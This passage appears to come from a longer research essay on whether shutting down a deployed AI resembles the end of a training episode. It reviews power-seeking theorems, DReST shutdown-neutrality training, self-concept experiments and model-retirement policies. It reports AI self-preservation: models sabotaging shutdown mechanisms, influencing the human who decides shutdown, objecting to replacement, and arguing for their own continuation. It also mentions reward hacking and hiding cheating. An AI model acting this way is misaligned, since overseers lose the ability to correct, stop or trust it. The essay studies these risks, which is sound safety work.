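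A more complicated simulation gave a more mixed result. A recommender system had to predict which news article a user would click, and its recommendations changed both the users' interests and which users stayed on the platform. The system could score better by learning to predict its users or by ending up with users who were easier to predict. With population-based training, both accuracy and the user base changed faster, with accuracy rising. Above about 60% accuracy, the user base also changed more than it did without population-based training at the same accuracy. Rotating systems among copies of the platform didn't noticeably reduce these changes. The copies had diverged, so a system moved to a new one faced users who called for different predictions.

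These are early results from very small systems. In the prisoner's dilemma, an "episode" is one step and the state does not reset, so the previous action carries over and a sacrifice in one episode can improve the next. Where each episode starts independently of how the last one ended, as in the corridor, a sacrifice cannot improve the next episode through the environment, so an outer selection process has no such benefit to select for.

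*MONA* (2025), a later paper on myopic training, addresses a related problem. Its method rewards an agent for its current step and for an overseer's approval of that step, but not for the results of its later actions. The agent then has no incentive to set up a reward hack that would succeed several steps later, even if it knows how. It may still have an incentive to manipulate the overseer, whose approval reflects a judgement about the future. This analysis covers only the reward that each action receives, not the pressure that a separate process would add by copying the agents with the best later scores.

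### Linking the episodes on purpose

Some researchers deliberately make reward in one run depend on earlier runs. Thornley, Roman and colleagues want agents that have no preference about how long they run before shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), they used a reward scheme called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) to train simple agents to collect coins in small grids, each containing a button that delays the end of the run.

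The agent plays a series of *mini-episodes* in the same grid, and the whole series is a *meta-episode*. For a coin of value c in mini-episode i, the reward is

$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length in the meta-episode, and k is the number of lengths available. The divisor m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length, so the best short run and the best long run both start out worth 1. Each time the agent repeats a length, that length becomes less rewarding compared with the alternative.

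Suppose there are two lengths and 32 mini-episodes, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the best coins it can for its chosen length. Its total reward is about 15.9 if it picks the same length every time, and its expected total is about 32.7 if it picks at random with even odds. Strict alternation would score 32.9, but the agent can't alternate because it can't tell one mini-episode from another. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best available policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each.

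The reset therefore erases the agent's record of earlier runs, but the count in the reward formula carries over. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-episode is closer to what researchers normally call an episode. On that reading, DReST is consistent with the finality claim, and its final boundary comes after the last mini-episode, much as the boundary comes after the last attempt for objectives that explicitly sum reward over several attempts.

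The agent also gives up less reward than it may seem. If it has taken the long route more often, the short route brings more reward right now, so even a learner that considered only the current mini-episode would be pushed back towards choosing the two with equal probability. The researchers tested this balance by dropping the divisor m, so that one length could offer a coin worth ten times the other. The agents still took the less valuable length at least about 11% of the time. With λ at 0.9, the small coin brings the larger reward once an agent has chosen the valuable length 22 more times than the other.

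### From one grid to language models

The 2024 agents each learned a table of action probabilities for one grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied DReST to neural networks and a small language model, and tested them on cases they had not seen in training. They used two measures. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. *Neutrality* measures how random the choice of length is, from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split between two lengths. (A 90–10 split scores about 0.47.)

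| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of probabilities, one grid (2024) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Neural network trained with PPO, new grids | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Neural network trained with A2C, new grids | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B language model, new prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

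The higher usefulness of the DReST networks surprised the researchers. They suspect that random choices kept the networks from overfitting to the training grids, since the ordinary PPO agent did better than the DReST one on those grids (0.95 against 0.89).

The language model was given a description of a grid and picked one of five courses of action. With ordinary reward, it pressed the button and took the larger coin in all 1,000 test prompts. With DReST, it did so in 436 and took the best short run in the other 564. Training updated the model eight times per meta-episode, using four answers each time. The model therefore learned to vary its choices even though no single update compared whole meta-episodes.

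Another test let the model influence the human who would decide when to shut it down. In Cullen and colleagues' example, a model that leaves the human alone gets 21 coins if it is shut down early and 46 if it is shut down late, and early shutdown has a 90% chance. Influencing the human lowers those amounts to 8 and 30 but raises the chance of late shutdown to 75%. The expected total is 24.5 coins with influence and 23.5 without. Models trained with ordinary reward chose to influence the human in 91% of 100 prompts, and DReST models did so in 47%.

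This is a large drop, but the theory behind DReST predicts a rate closer to zero. An agent that won't give up coins to change its shutdown time should leave the human alone, because that brings more coins at both lengths. 47% is also about what a model would score if it had simply learned to pick at random between the two options. Thornley and colleagues argue that more capable agents would not carry their randomness over to this choice, since it makes little sense to leave a choice to chance and then give something up to shift the odds. The results from the 3-billion-parameter model don't settle whether they are right.

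### Selection in ordinary development

DReST links runs explicitly through the reward. Population-based training can also link them, but it is easier to overlook because adding it changes neither the return nor the discount factor. Carlsmith describes 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of the strategy game StarCraft, after which the developers keep the agent that did best in the last game. An agent that could give up reward in early games to do better in the last would have an advantage, even if each game had its own return and every update stopped at the end of a game.

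Researchers also select in a looser way when they try different algorithms and keep the ones that work. Carlsmith expects such selection to be much weaker than the updates within training, which seems likely because developers compare far fewer candidates than a training run makes updates. But Krueger and colleagues' learners cooperated even though their own updates steadily pushed them not to, so an outer process isn't always weaker. The training process as a whole can select across episodes even when the return ends with each episode. To find out whether it does, a developer has to check where the return stops, what carries over between episodes, and how the surviving policies were chosen.

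## Does a trained model care only about what the return counted?

A trained model does not necessarily care only about what the return counted. The return determines which behaviour training reinforces, but several goals can produce the same behaviour. A "goal" here is whatever best predicts what a policy does in situations training did not cover. The question hardly matters for the corridor robot, whose policy is little more than a list of moves for three tiles. It matters more for a system that can find new ways to reach the same result in an unfamiliar place.

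Researchers have seen the gap between return and goal in CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) uses this example to show that "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training rewards.

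Goals can be ambiguous about time in the same way. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines training a model to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins in the next ten minutes or coins over all time. If nothing it does in those ten minutes affects how many coins it gets later, both goals lead to the same actions and earn the same reward. So the model may care about coins it gets after the ten minutes, even though the return doesn't count them.

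The two goals lead to different behavior when the model can give up coins now for coins later. Suppose it could spend nine of its ten minutes building a machine that makes coins for years. A model that wanted coins over all time would build the machine and collect very little before the episode ended, so training would penalize that choice. But if a script wipes the environment after every episode, the machine never makes a coin, and a model that knows this has no reason to build it. Resets therefore remove many of the occasions when training would penalize the longer-term goal.

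Even within a single episode, caring about what happens after the end can still sometimes lower the return. The hopper that threw itself forward just before time ran out gained a little distance by ignoring what came next. A policy that also cared about staying upright afterwards would have skipped the dive and scored slightly less.

### Do goals come with time limits?

One argument for expecting longer goals is that a time limit is an extra condition, which training may never teach. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem. "Solve the problem" is a natural goal for it to learn, and a model with that goal might still care after five minutes whether somebody solves it. A model with the longer goal could even earn more reward, if that goal is simpler and leaves more of the model's capacity free for the task.

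Developers may also want a model to have longer-term goals. A company that cares about long-term profit might reward a model today for decisions that look good for profit over many years. If the company judges those decisions well, the model that earns the most reward may be one that aims at long-term profit.

Carlsmith also compares training with evolution. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected people for what their actions will cause in a trillion years, yet some people care about consequences that far off. The example shows that a selection process can produce goals about outcomes that played no part in the selection, but not how often this happens.

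However, training never directly rewards a model for caring about later consequences, and it penalizes the model whenever that caring reduces reward. A model that spent its five minutes writing an appeal to the world to solve the problem within a century would get a low score. Developers can also deliberately set up trades like the coin machine and train the model not to sacrifice reward now. Carlsmith thinks this works best before the model understands that it is in training, because after that it might turn down the trade for strategic reasons.

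A goal with no time limit can also concern nothing beyond the end of an episode. If a model's goal is to answer honestly, it has succeeded or failed once it has answered, and the goal may not cover what the answer leads to.

A model might not measure time in episodes. It might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks, because that was its limit in training. In use, a customer might take a week to send each reply, so the same 100 clicks could take months. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes it more likely that a model's goals will outlast the episode in calendar time.

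### Counting the goals that fit

Krakovna and Kramár apply this ambiguity to shutdown. They represent a learned goal as a reward function over states. They call a goal *training-compatible* if, in every state the agent visited during training, the trained agent's action is the best one under that goal. The agent then reaches a new state where one action shuts it down. The agent never entered the terminal shutdown state in training, and its other actions also lead only to new states.

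Krakovna and Kramár prove that most training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown:

1. The rewards of unvisited states have no effect on behaviour in training. Shuffling those rewards among the new states therefore turns one compatible goal into another.
2. The agent can enter shutdown only once, so the reward for it counts once. It can return to some other states again and again. If the discount factor is high enough, the reward for such a state counts more than once in total, say V times.
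3. Suppose shutdown is best under some goal. Its reward must then be larger than the reward r for any of these repeatable states:

$$\gamma\, r_{\text{shutdown}} \ge \gamma\, V\, r_{\text{repeatable}} \quad\text{with } V > 1$$

4. If the two rewards trade places, the larger one now counts V times, and shutdown is no longer best. With n repeatable states there are n such swaps, and each gives a different goal. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding it.

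Suppose someone moves the corridor robot to a new building. It can switch itself off for good, or choose one of three rooms and stay there forever. With γ at 0.9, the reward for a room counts ten times. Start with a goal that gives 30 to shutdown and 0, 1 and 2 to the rooms, and make the three swaps:

| Goal | Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Return from shutdown | Return from the best room |
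|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 27 | 18 |
| Swap with A | 0 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 270 |
| Swap with B | 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 | 0.9 | 270 |
| Swap with C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 1.8 | 270 |

There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards, and 18 of them favour a room. That is three quarters, the minimum the theorem gives for three repeatable states. With 99 rooms, the minimum would be 99%.

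Step 2 relies on shutdown being final, since its reward counts only once. So someone can accept that every ending is final for the agent's goal and still expect the agent to avoid endings. The theorem also assumes that rewards are never negative, which matters here for the same reason it matters to whether an ideal agent avoids death. If the four rewards were −1, −2, −3 and −30, 18 of the 24 assignments would favour shutdown.

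### From a count to a probability

To turn the share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. They describe this as a simplification. It is probably the weakest part of the argument, because neural networks usually extend what they have learned to states that resemble familiar ones. The CoinRun agent's behavior also fits the assumption poorly, since an agent whose goal assigned random rewards to the new levels would have no particular reason to keep running to the end.

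The proof also requires that the agent cannot return to any state it knows from training. This condition fits a robot in an unfamiliar building better than a software assistant that would go back to ordinary work if nobody switched it off.

The theorem still holds for a trained agent that has already reached many terminal states. The robot's ten thousand arrivals at the door place no constraint on the reward for a different terminal state, so the same proof applies.

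Suppose instead that the robot's goal treats shutdown and the door as the same state. Training then limits the reward for shutdown, and swapping that reward with another might make the goal incompatible with training, so the n/(n + 1) figure no longer follows. But if the door's reward is 10, shutting down is worth 9, and staying in any room that gives more than 1 per step is better.

We can learn even less from endings that the agent could not influence. If every episode stops after 200 steps whatever the agent does, a reward for the final state adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so compatible goals can give that state any reward. Training rules out many more goals if it includes real choices about shutdown, because a compatible goal must then make the agent's choice the best one in each of those states. The number of endings an agent has been through is therefore a poor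 guide to how it values them.

### Whose reward, and for how long?

Some models may come to seek reward itself rather than coins or profit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that such a model might want high reward on the current episode, strong reinforcement of each action, or to be deployed regardless of the reward it gets. A model that wants only reward on the current episode has nothing to gain from later ones. But a model might also count reward earned by every copy that shares its weights, or by every model with the same name.

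Training before reinforcement learning may favour this wider scope. Much of the text the model is trained on refers to an AI system in the singular, by its product name, as if all its conversations belonged to one individual. Developers may then train the model to keep a consistent character across conversations. When it starts to seek reward, "my reward" could already mean the reward of all its copies. If training episodes never affect one another, pursuing this wider goal does not reduce the reward in any episode, so training does not select against it.

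When episodes do interact, caring about reward across all of them can reduce the reward a model earns in one. For example, developers might ask a model, in a separate episode, whether it cheated on an earlier task, and reward it for an honest answer. A model with this wider goal might hide the cheating so that nobody closes the loophole, and would then lose the reward for honesty. Several copies of a model might also work on one program, each rewarded only for its own part. A copy that stops to help another may finish less of its own work and so earn less, much as an agent that cooperates with its successor gives up some of its own reward.

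These pressures may narrow the goal fairly easily. The broad and narrow goals both aim at reward and differ only in whose reward counts, so a small change in what the model takes to be itself might be enough to turn one into the other. Reasoning about later episodes also takes effort that could go into the current one.

In 2026, researchers who weighed these arguments estimated that, if a near-future model seeks reward, there is a 55% chance that it seeks reward only on the current episode and a 45% chance that it seeks reward beyond it. They slightly favoured the narrower goal, partly because they expected some interaction between training episodes and thought a model's idea of itself is easy to change. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they leave the question largely unsettled.

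### What a model takes itself to be

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested part of this argument by changing what five open-weight models said "I" refers to. They trained one set of models to identify with their current running process, which ends for good when it stops, and another set to identify with their weights, which survive as long as a copy exists anywhere. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues, filtered so that none expressed a wish, a value judgement or an intention.

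These two self-descriptions resemble the two views of an episode's end. If a model is its running process, it ends permanently with each conversation, but if it is its weights, it comes back whenever somebody starts a new conversation.

The models that identified with their process became 52 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to end it and let a new process take over. The models that identified with their weights rejected that proposal at a rate within 12 points of the original models' rate, but they became 45 points more likely to object to a proposal to replace their weights and delete every copy.

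Hao and Ho also asked the models to approve a plan that would shut down the current deployment, delete its weights and give its work to a substitute:

| Model | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Identifies with its running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Identifies with its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |

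How much an ending matters to a model can depend on what the model has learned to count as itself. Believing that every ending is final made these models less willing to accept one. A broader idea of the self made them more willing to accept the end of one process but more resistant to losing their weights.

The effect was similar across five models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. But the models only chose between options in written scenarios, and the researchers trained each version once. The experiment also changed the models' self-descriptions directly, so it is weak evidence of which self-description ordinary reinforcement learning would produce.

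### When staying on becomes an end in itself

A model that cares only about the return might still resist an ending if its reward function is wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, trace one such error to learning a reward from people's choices between clips of behaviour. Someone may prefer a clip because of where it is leading, even if nothing good has happened yet, but the method treats that preference as a sign of reward within the clip. In the simplest case, where people compare single steps from the same state and data is unlimited, the paper proves that the method learns the value function, give or take a constant, instead of the reward.

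Even a slight error of this kind can do a lot of damage. Marklund and colleagues describe a task with a waiting state, a preparation state and a goal. In an illustrative version, waiting gives a reward of 0, and the agent has a 1% chance per step of moving on to preparation. Preparation gives -1 and the goal gives 100, after which the agent returns to waiting. The agent can stay in the preparation state indefinitely.

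| | Average true reward per step | Average learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on to the goal each time | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays in preparation | −1 | 5 |

The learned reward here is correct except that it gives 5 for preparation, because preparation leads to something good. That one error is enough to make the agent stay in preparation forever, which is the worst it can do by the true reward.

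Marklund and colleagues discuss a similar case from other researchers' experiments with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to cross a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward gave it credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and cut off any further reward.

Marklund and colleagues extend the idea to shutdown with a hypothetical case. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down, and the learned reward gives it some credit for each step towards doing so. The agent may then earn the highest return by staying on and repeating those steps. Staying on has become an end in itself, although the people wanted the opposite. The corridor robot stayed away from the door for the same reason once it got a bonus of 2 per step, and neither case requires a goal that extends beyond the return.

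### How far ahead do trained models look?

Researchers usually measure how language models value delayed rewards by asking them questions about money. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) found that language models discounted the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. In the usual formula for such questionnaires, an amount A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. At the human rate of about 0.013, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now. The models' rates were below 0.005, which makes the same offer worth about $67 or more.

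This does not reveal a stable long-term goal. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered a small model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. In some prompts they set a deadline of between one and five years, which only the first option could meet. The model still picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only large commercial ones and a few smaller models from the same families chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

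*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic discount curve, like the formula above, and that this curve fits larger models better than smaller ones. It takes this as a sign that these models place considerable weight on the future. The γ in a standard return gives an exponential curve, not a hyperbolic one. People also discount hyperbolically, so the models may well have picked up the pattern from human writing rather than from the discount factor in their training.

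A model's failure to act for the long term does not show that its goals are short-term. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 leading models buy stock for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. The 90 days formed a single episode, and the score covered all of it. In some runs, customers who received too little then ordered less for weeks. The researchers checked 323 such runs, by nine of the models. The model wrote down the link between the shortage and the smaller orders in 21% of them, and it also protected all its customers within three days in only 4%. These models often missed delayed effects that counted towards their score, so a model that neglects effects beyond an episode boundary could be showing a lack of skill as easily as a lack of concern.

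None of these experiments varied the point at which the return stops. A more direct test would train otherwise identical models on returns of different lengths, then give each model a choice between reward before its return stops and a benefit after that point. The test would also need to check that the models can plan that far ahead when the later benefit counts toward the return.

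## Is shutting down a deployed system like the end of an episode?

Formal models often represent shutdown and the end of an episode in the same way, as a terminal state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of terminal state for the "game over" screen in Pac-Man, which ends an episode, and for the shutdown of an agent. If an agent treats the two differently, the cause must be what the agent is maximizing or something the model leaves out.

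### Why most goals favour staying on

Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unending run. Rewards earned along the way don't affect that average, so only where the agent ends up matters. It could end up in a loop of several states or in a single state where it can stay.

If the robot in the unfamiliar building has the same four rewards spread across the off state and the three rooms, the best place is now whichever has the 30. As before, that is a room in three quarters of the assignments.

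The general result has the same form. Shuffling the rewards of any reward function among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. For any one state in which the agent could stay, at least as many of these functions make it best to end up elsewhere as make it best to end up there. If that state is terminal, an agent that does better elsewhere has to avoid it entirely, because the agent could never leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-reward maximizers tend to avoid shutdown and would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

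Krakovna and Kramár's theorem gets a similar count because the reward for shutdown counts only once. Here the reward for being off repeats at every step, like the reward for staying in a room, so being off need not be worth zero. If a designer fixes it at zero, as the episodic convention does, and each room's reward is as likely to be negative as positive, being off is best only when all three rooms have negative rewards, which happens one time in eight.

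The argument holds only if the robot can't leave the off state. Turner and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't imply that an agent will avoid states it can leave again, such as the middle of a room, where it might stop for a moment. If someone is certain to switch the robot back on an hour later, being off is also a temporary pause, and a finite pause doesn't change the average reward over an unending run. Whether the robot is restarted therefore matters a great deal to this agent, because reward after the restart still counts.

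For the same reason, the theorem has little bearing on a system working on one graded task. A single reward of 10 adds nothing to an average over an unending run. The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

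### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but objects to what people infer from it. One objection is that arguments for catastrophe require agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, whereas the theorem concerns agents that avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean roughly the ability to achieve a range of goals, which would also be useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. This objection matters less here because it doesn't affect the claim about shutdown.

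A more damaging objection starts from Thorstad's Dreamland thought experiment. Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's off state with nine sleep states. The robot can move freely among them but can never leave Dreamland, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Nine of the twelve places where the robot can settle are now in Dreamland. By the same count as before, three quarters of the reward assignments favour going to sleep, although nothing about the rooms has changed.

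If agents really preferred options that lead to more states, developers could stop them from avoiding shutdown by adding sleep states. If that didn't work, the reason would presumably be that a sophisticated agent would see that the sleep states are much alike and value them about the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents prefer, and it can't support a prediction that they will avoid a single off state.

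Thorstad also questions whether the shuffled goals are relevant to any actual agent. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the options gives many more criminal goals. None of this makes the person more likely to commit a crime. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad makes a similar point against Krakovna and Kramár, arguing that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because albino snakes never came up in training.

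Turner and colleagues partly grant this, noting that some shuffled versions of a goal may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The count is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal. Developers of a trained system usually know quite a bit more, so it is more useful to ask what a system with a particular goal would lose from a particular ending.

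### Three ways to switch a system off

Suppose a deployed system is working on a task that gives a reward of 10 for success, and it has a 0.8 chance of succeeding, so its expected reward is 8. If an operator shuts it down now and nobody finishes the task, the system loses that expected reward. If the operator waits until the task is graded, the system loses nothing, because the return is already complete.

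If the system could avoid the switch-off by taking a penalty of 1, a return-maximizer would do so in mid-task, because it would end up with 7 instead of 0. After the grade, it would lose 1 and gain nothing by doing so. The two endings are equally final for the return and differ only in how much reward was still to come. The mid-task switch-off resembles a fall that ends the hopper's episode early, and the later one resembles the corridor robot's arrival at the door.

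The system doesn't need to be sure of success before it tries. An attempt that loses 1 unit of reward and has no other consequences is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-eight chance of working.

Whether training taught the system that a stop forfeits future reward depends on how developers labelled interruptions. The learning target after a mid-task stop was 0 if they treated the stop as terminal and about 8 if they treated it as truncation.

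Retirement is the withdrawal of a model from service, usually in favour of a newer one. Suppose it comes between tasks, when the system would otherwise have gone on to do 100 more, and the replacement succeeds 90% of the time. What the system loses depends on what its goal counts:

| What the goal counts | Loss if switched off mid-task | Loss if switched off after grading | Loss if retired |
|---|---|---|---|
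| Reward on the current task | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own reward on every task | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Success on every task, whoever does it | 8 | 0 | −100 |

In the first two columns, someone restarts the system for its next task. The three goals have the same implications for everyday switch-offs but different ones for retirement. A system with the last goal should favor retirement, since its replacement will do better. If the replacement succeeded only 70% of the time, the −100 would become 100 and the system would have a reason to resist.

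The same events look different under the four senses of "final":

| Final for... | Switched off mid-task | Switched off after grading | Retired between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| the return | Yes, unless someone resumes the task | Yes, since the grading | Yes, since the last grading |
| the environment | Depends on what the system did | Depends on what the system did | Depends on what the system did |
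| learning | Only if developers have finished training it | Only if developers have finished training it | Usually |
| the system | No | No | Only if nobody keeps the weights |

Every entry in the second row is the same because shutting a system down doesn't determine whether anyone can undo its work. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup but may not be able to recall a payment.

In the first row, a mid-task switch-off can be less final than the end of a training episode. Someone may restart the system and let it continue earning reward on the same task, whereas no restart can add to the return of a training episode that has reached its terminal state. If the chance of such a restart is p, and the delay doesn't matter, the expected loss from the switch-off is only 8 × (1 − p). When p is above 7/8, this is less than the 1 unit of reward the system would lose by avoiding the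 switch-off.

### Retired models that can return

Retirement often isn't the end of the model either. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gives is that it doesn't want to rule out any options permanently. It retires models because the cost of keeping them available is roughly proportional to their number.

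Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists retirement dates, repeats the company's commitment to preserve model weights. On that page, "retired" means that customers can no longer use the model and requests to it fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on November 30, 2026. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again but gives no date.

A retired model can remain available to some users. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Opus 3 on January 5, 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. It has not promised to do the same for every future model. OpenAI (2026) reports that it withdrew GPT-4o, brought it back during the release of GPT-5 because some users asked for it, and then set February 13, 2026 as the date for retiring it from ChatGPT again,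 while leaving developers' access unchanged for the time being.

Anthropic's promise may be unusual. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went beyond anything they had seen from other AI labs.

Storing the weights helps a system with the middle goal in the table only if somebody runs them again. If there is a 10% chance that the system will run again and do the same amount of work, its expected loss falls from 800 to 720. Storage could matter more to a model that regards itself as its weights, like the models Hao and Ho trained, because it might object to deletion whether or not it ever ran again.

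### What models do when someone tries to stop them

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some of the thirteen language models tested sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This happened in up to 97% of trials even when the models were explicitly instructed not to interfere.

One reply is that the instructions were ambiguous. When a model is told both to finish a task and to accept shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. Thorstad reports that DeepMind's interpretability team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by clarifying the instructions. The resistance did not return even when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

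This fits the worked example quite well, since the resistance appeared when stopping would prevent the models from finishing the task and disappeared when it wouldn't. That pattern is evidence against a general drive to survive. But a system doesn't need such a drive to interfere with a switch, because a goal of finishing the task is enough. The behaviour also depends heavily on wording, which is a little worrying because the person who writes the instructions may not foresee the conflict.

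These models are no longer the latest, and newer ones may be less averse to retirement. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports such a trend in data from Anima Labs, a research group that objects strongly to how AI companies retire models. The trend doesn't obviously help the group's case, which makes it somewhat more credible. Starlight suspects that newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the companies that make them. The companies may also have trained them to accept retirement, as Anthropic says it tries to do. A model's attitude to retirement is only indirect evidence of whether it would interfere with an off switch during a task.

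### A request to stop carries information

An episode's time limit usually gives the agent no information about how well it is doing. A person who asks a deployed system to stop probably has a reason, and Thorstad argues that formal work on shutdown tends to leave this out.

The argument is a response to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence a shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. In the worked example, the system is the first kind of agent when it is in the middle of a task, because it would gain 8 by staying on.

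Thorstad compares this with a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it than not, but if ordered to drop it, the dog would rather obey. A system could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to stop when asked.

The request could also change what the system believes. Suppose that after a request to stop, the system thinks there is a 10% chance that carrying on would do harm worth −100, and that otherwise carrying on is still worth 8. Carrying on is then worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8, so stopping is better. This reasoning applies only if the system's goal counts the harm. If the goal covers only the grade for the task, and the grader wouldn't notice the harm, the request doesn't change the calculation.

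Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would care, at least after a request. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering by hand. They disagree mainly about how much respect for people's wishes a system will already have.

Another approach is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run, as DReST does. Thorstad objects that such an agent still chooses short runs about half the time, even when a longer one would let it collect far more. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training, which tests so far haven't settled.

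### Which of the claimed differences hold up

For a system trained to maximize single-episode returns, shutdown is no more final than the end of an episode, because coming back after an episode never added anything to the return. This finality argument answers the objection people usually raise first, that an agent comes back after an episode but not after shutdown. That contrast is also factually shaky, since operators restart deployed systems all the time and retired models sometimes return. The objection does hold for agents whose objective counts reward through a reset, including Turner and colleagues' average-reward maximizers, and for models that have come to care about later episodes.

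Some losses in training are irreversible, because resetting the environment doesn't restore the return lost in an earlier episode. If the corridor robot falls down the stairs at step 20 of a 100-step episode, it loses any reward it could have earned upstairs in the other 80 steps, and later episodes can't make up for it in that episode's return.

The claim is still partly right. If the robot falls at step 99, it loses very little return, and the script puts it back at the top. In a customer's building, it would lie there until somebody carried it up. Training with resets can therefore produce a policy that is too careless about lasting damage. The finality argument helps to explain why, since damage that shows up only after the episode ends doesn't reduce the agent's return. But this difference between training and deployment concerns what a system does before it stops more than how it responds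 to being stopped.

Training teaches an agent about what leads to an ending but never shows it the aftermath. A deployed system that is shut down doesn't see the aftermath either, so the two kinds of ending are alike in this respect. But we can't infer from the finality argument what a model will want to happen after it stops, and training had little opportunity to correct those wants.

A deployed system might instead have goals about the world, and the finality argument doesn't apply to those. It shows only that the return stops, and what the system cares about may continue after that. A system that wants a disease cured, or wants its own values to win out, can lose a great deal by being retired even if retirement doesn't reduce its return.

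There is some evidence of behaviour like this. Anthropic reports that in test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, especially if the new model didn't share its values. A system that cared only about the return of its current task would have no reason to care about its successor's values. The scenarios were fictional, and the model may have been repeating what people have written about AI systems in that position. But a goal about the world would explain why the successor's values made a difference, which the finality argument cannot do.
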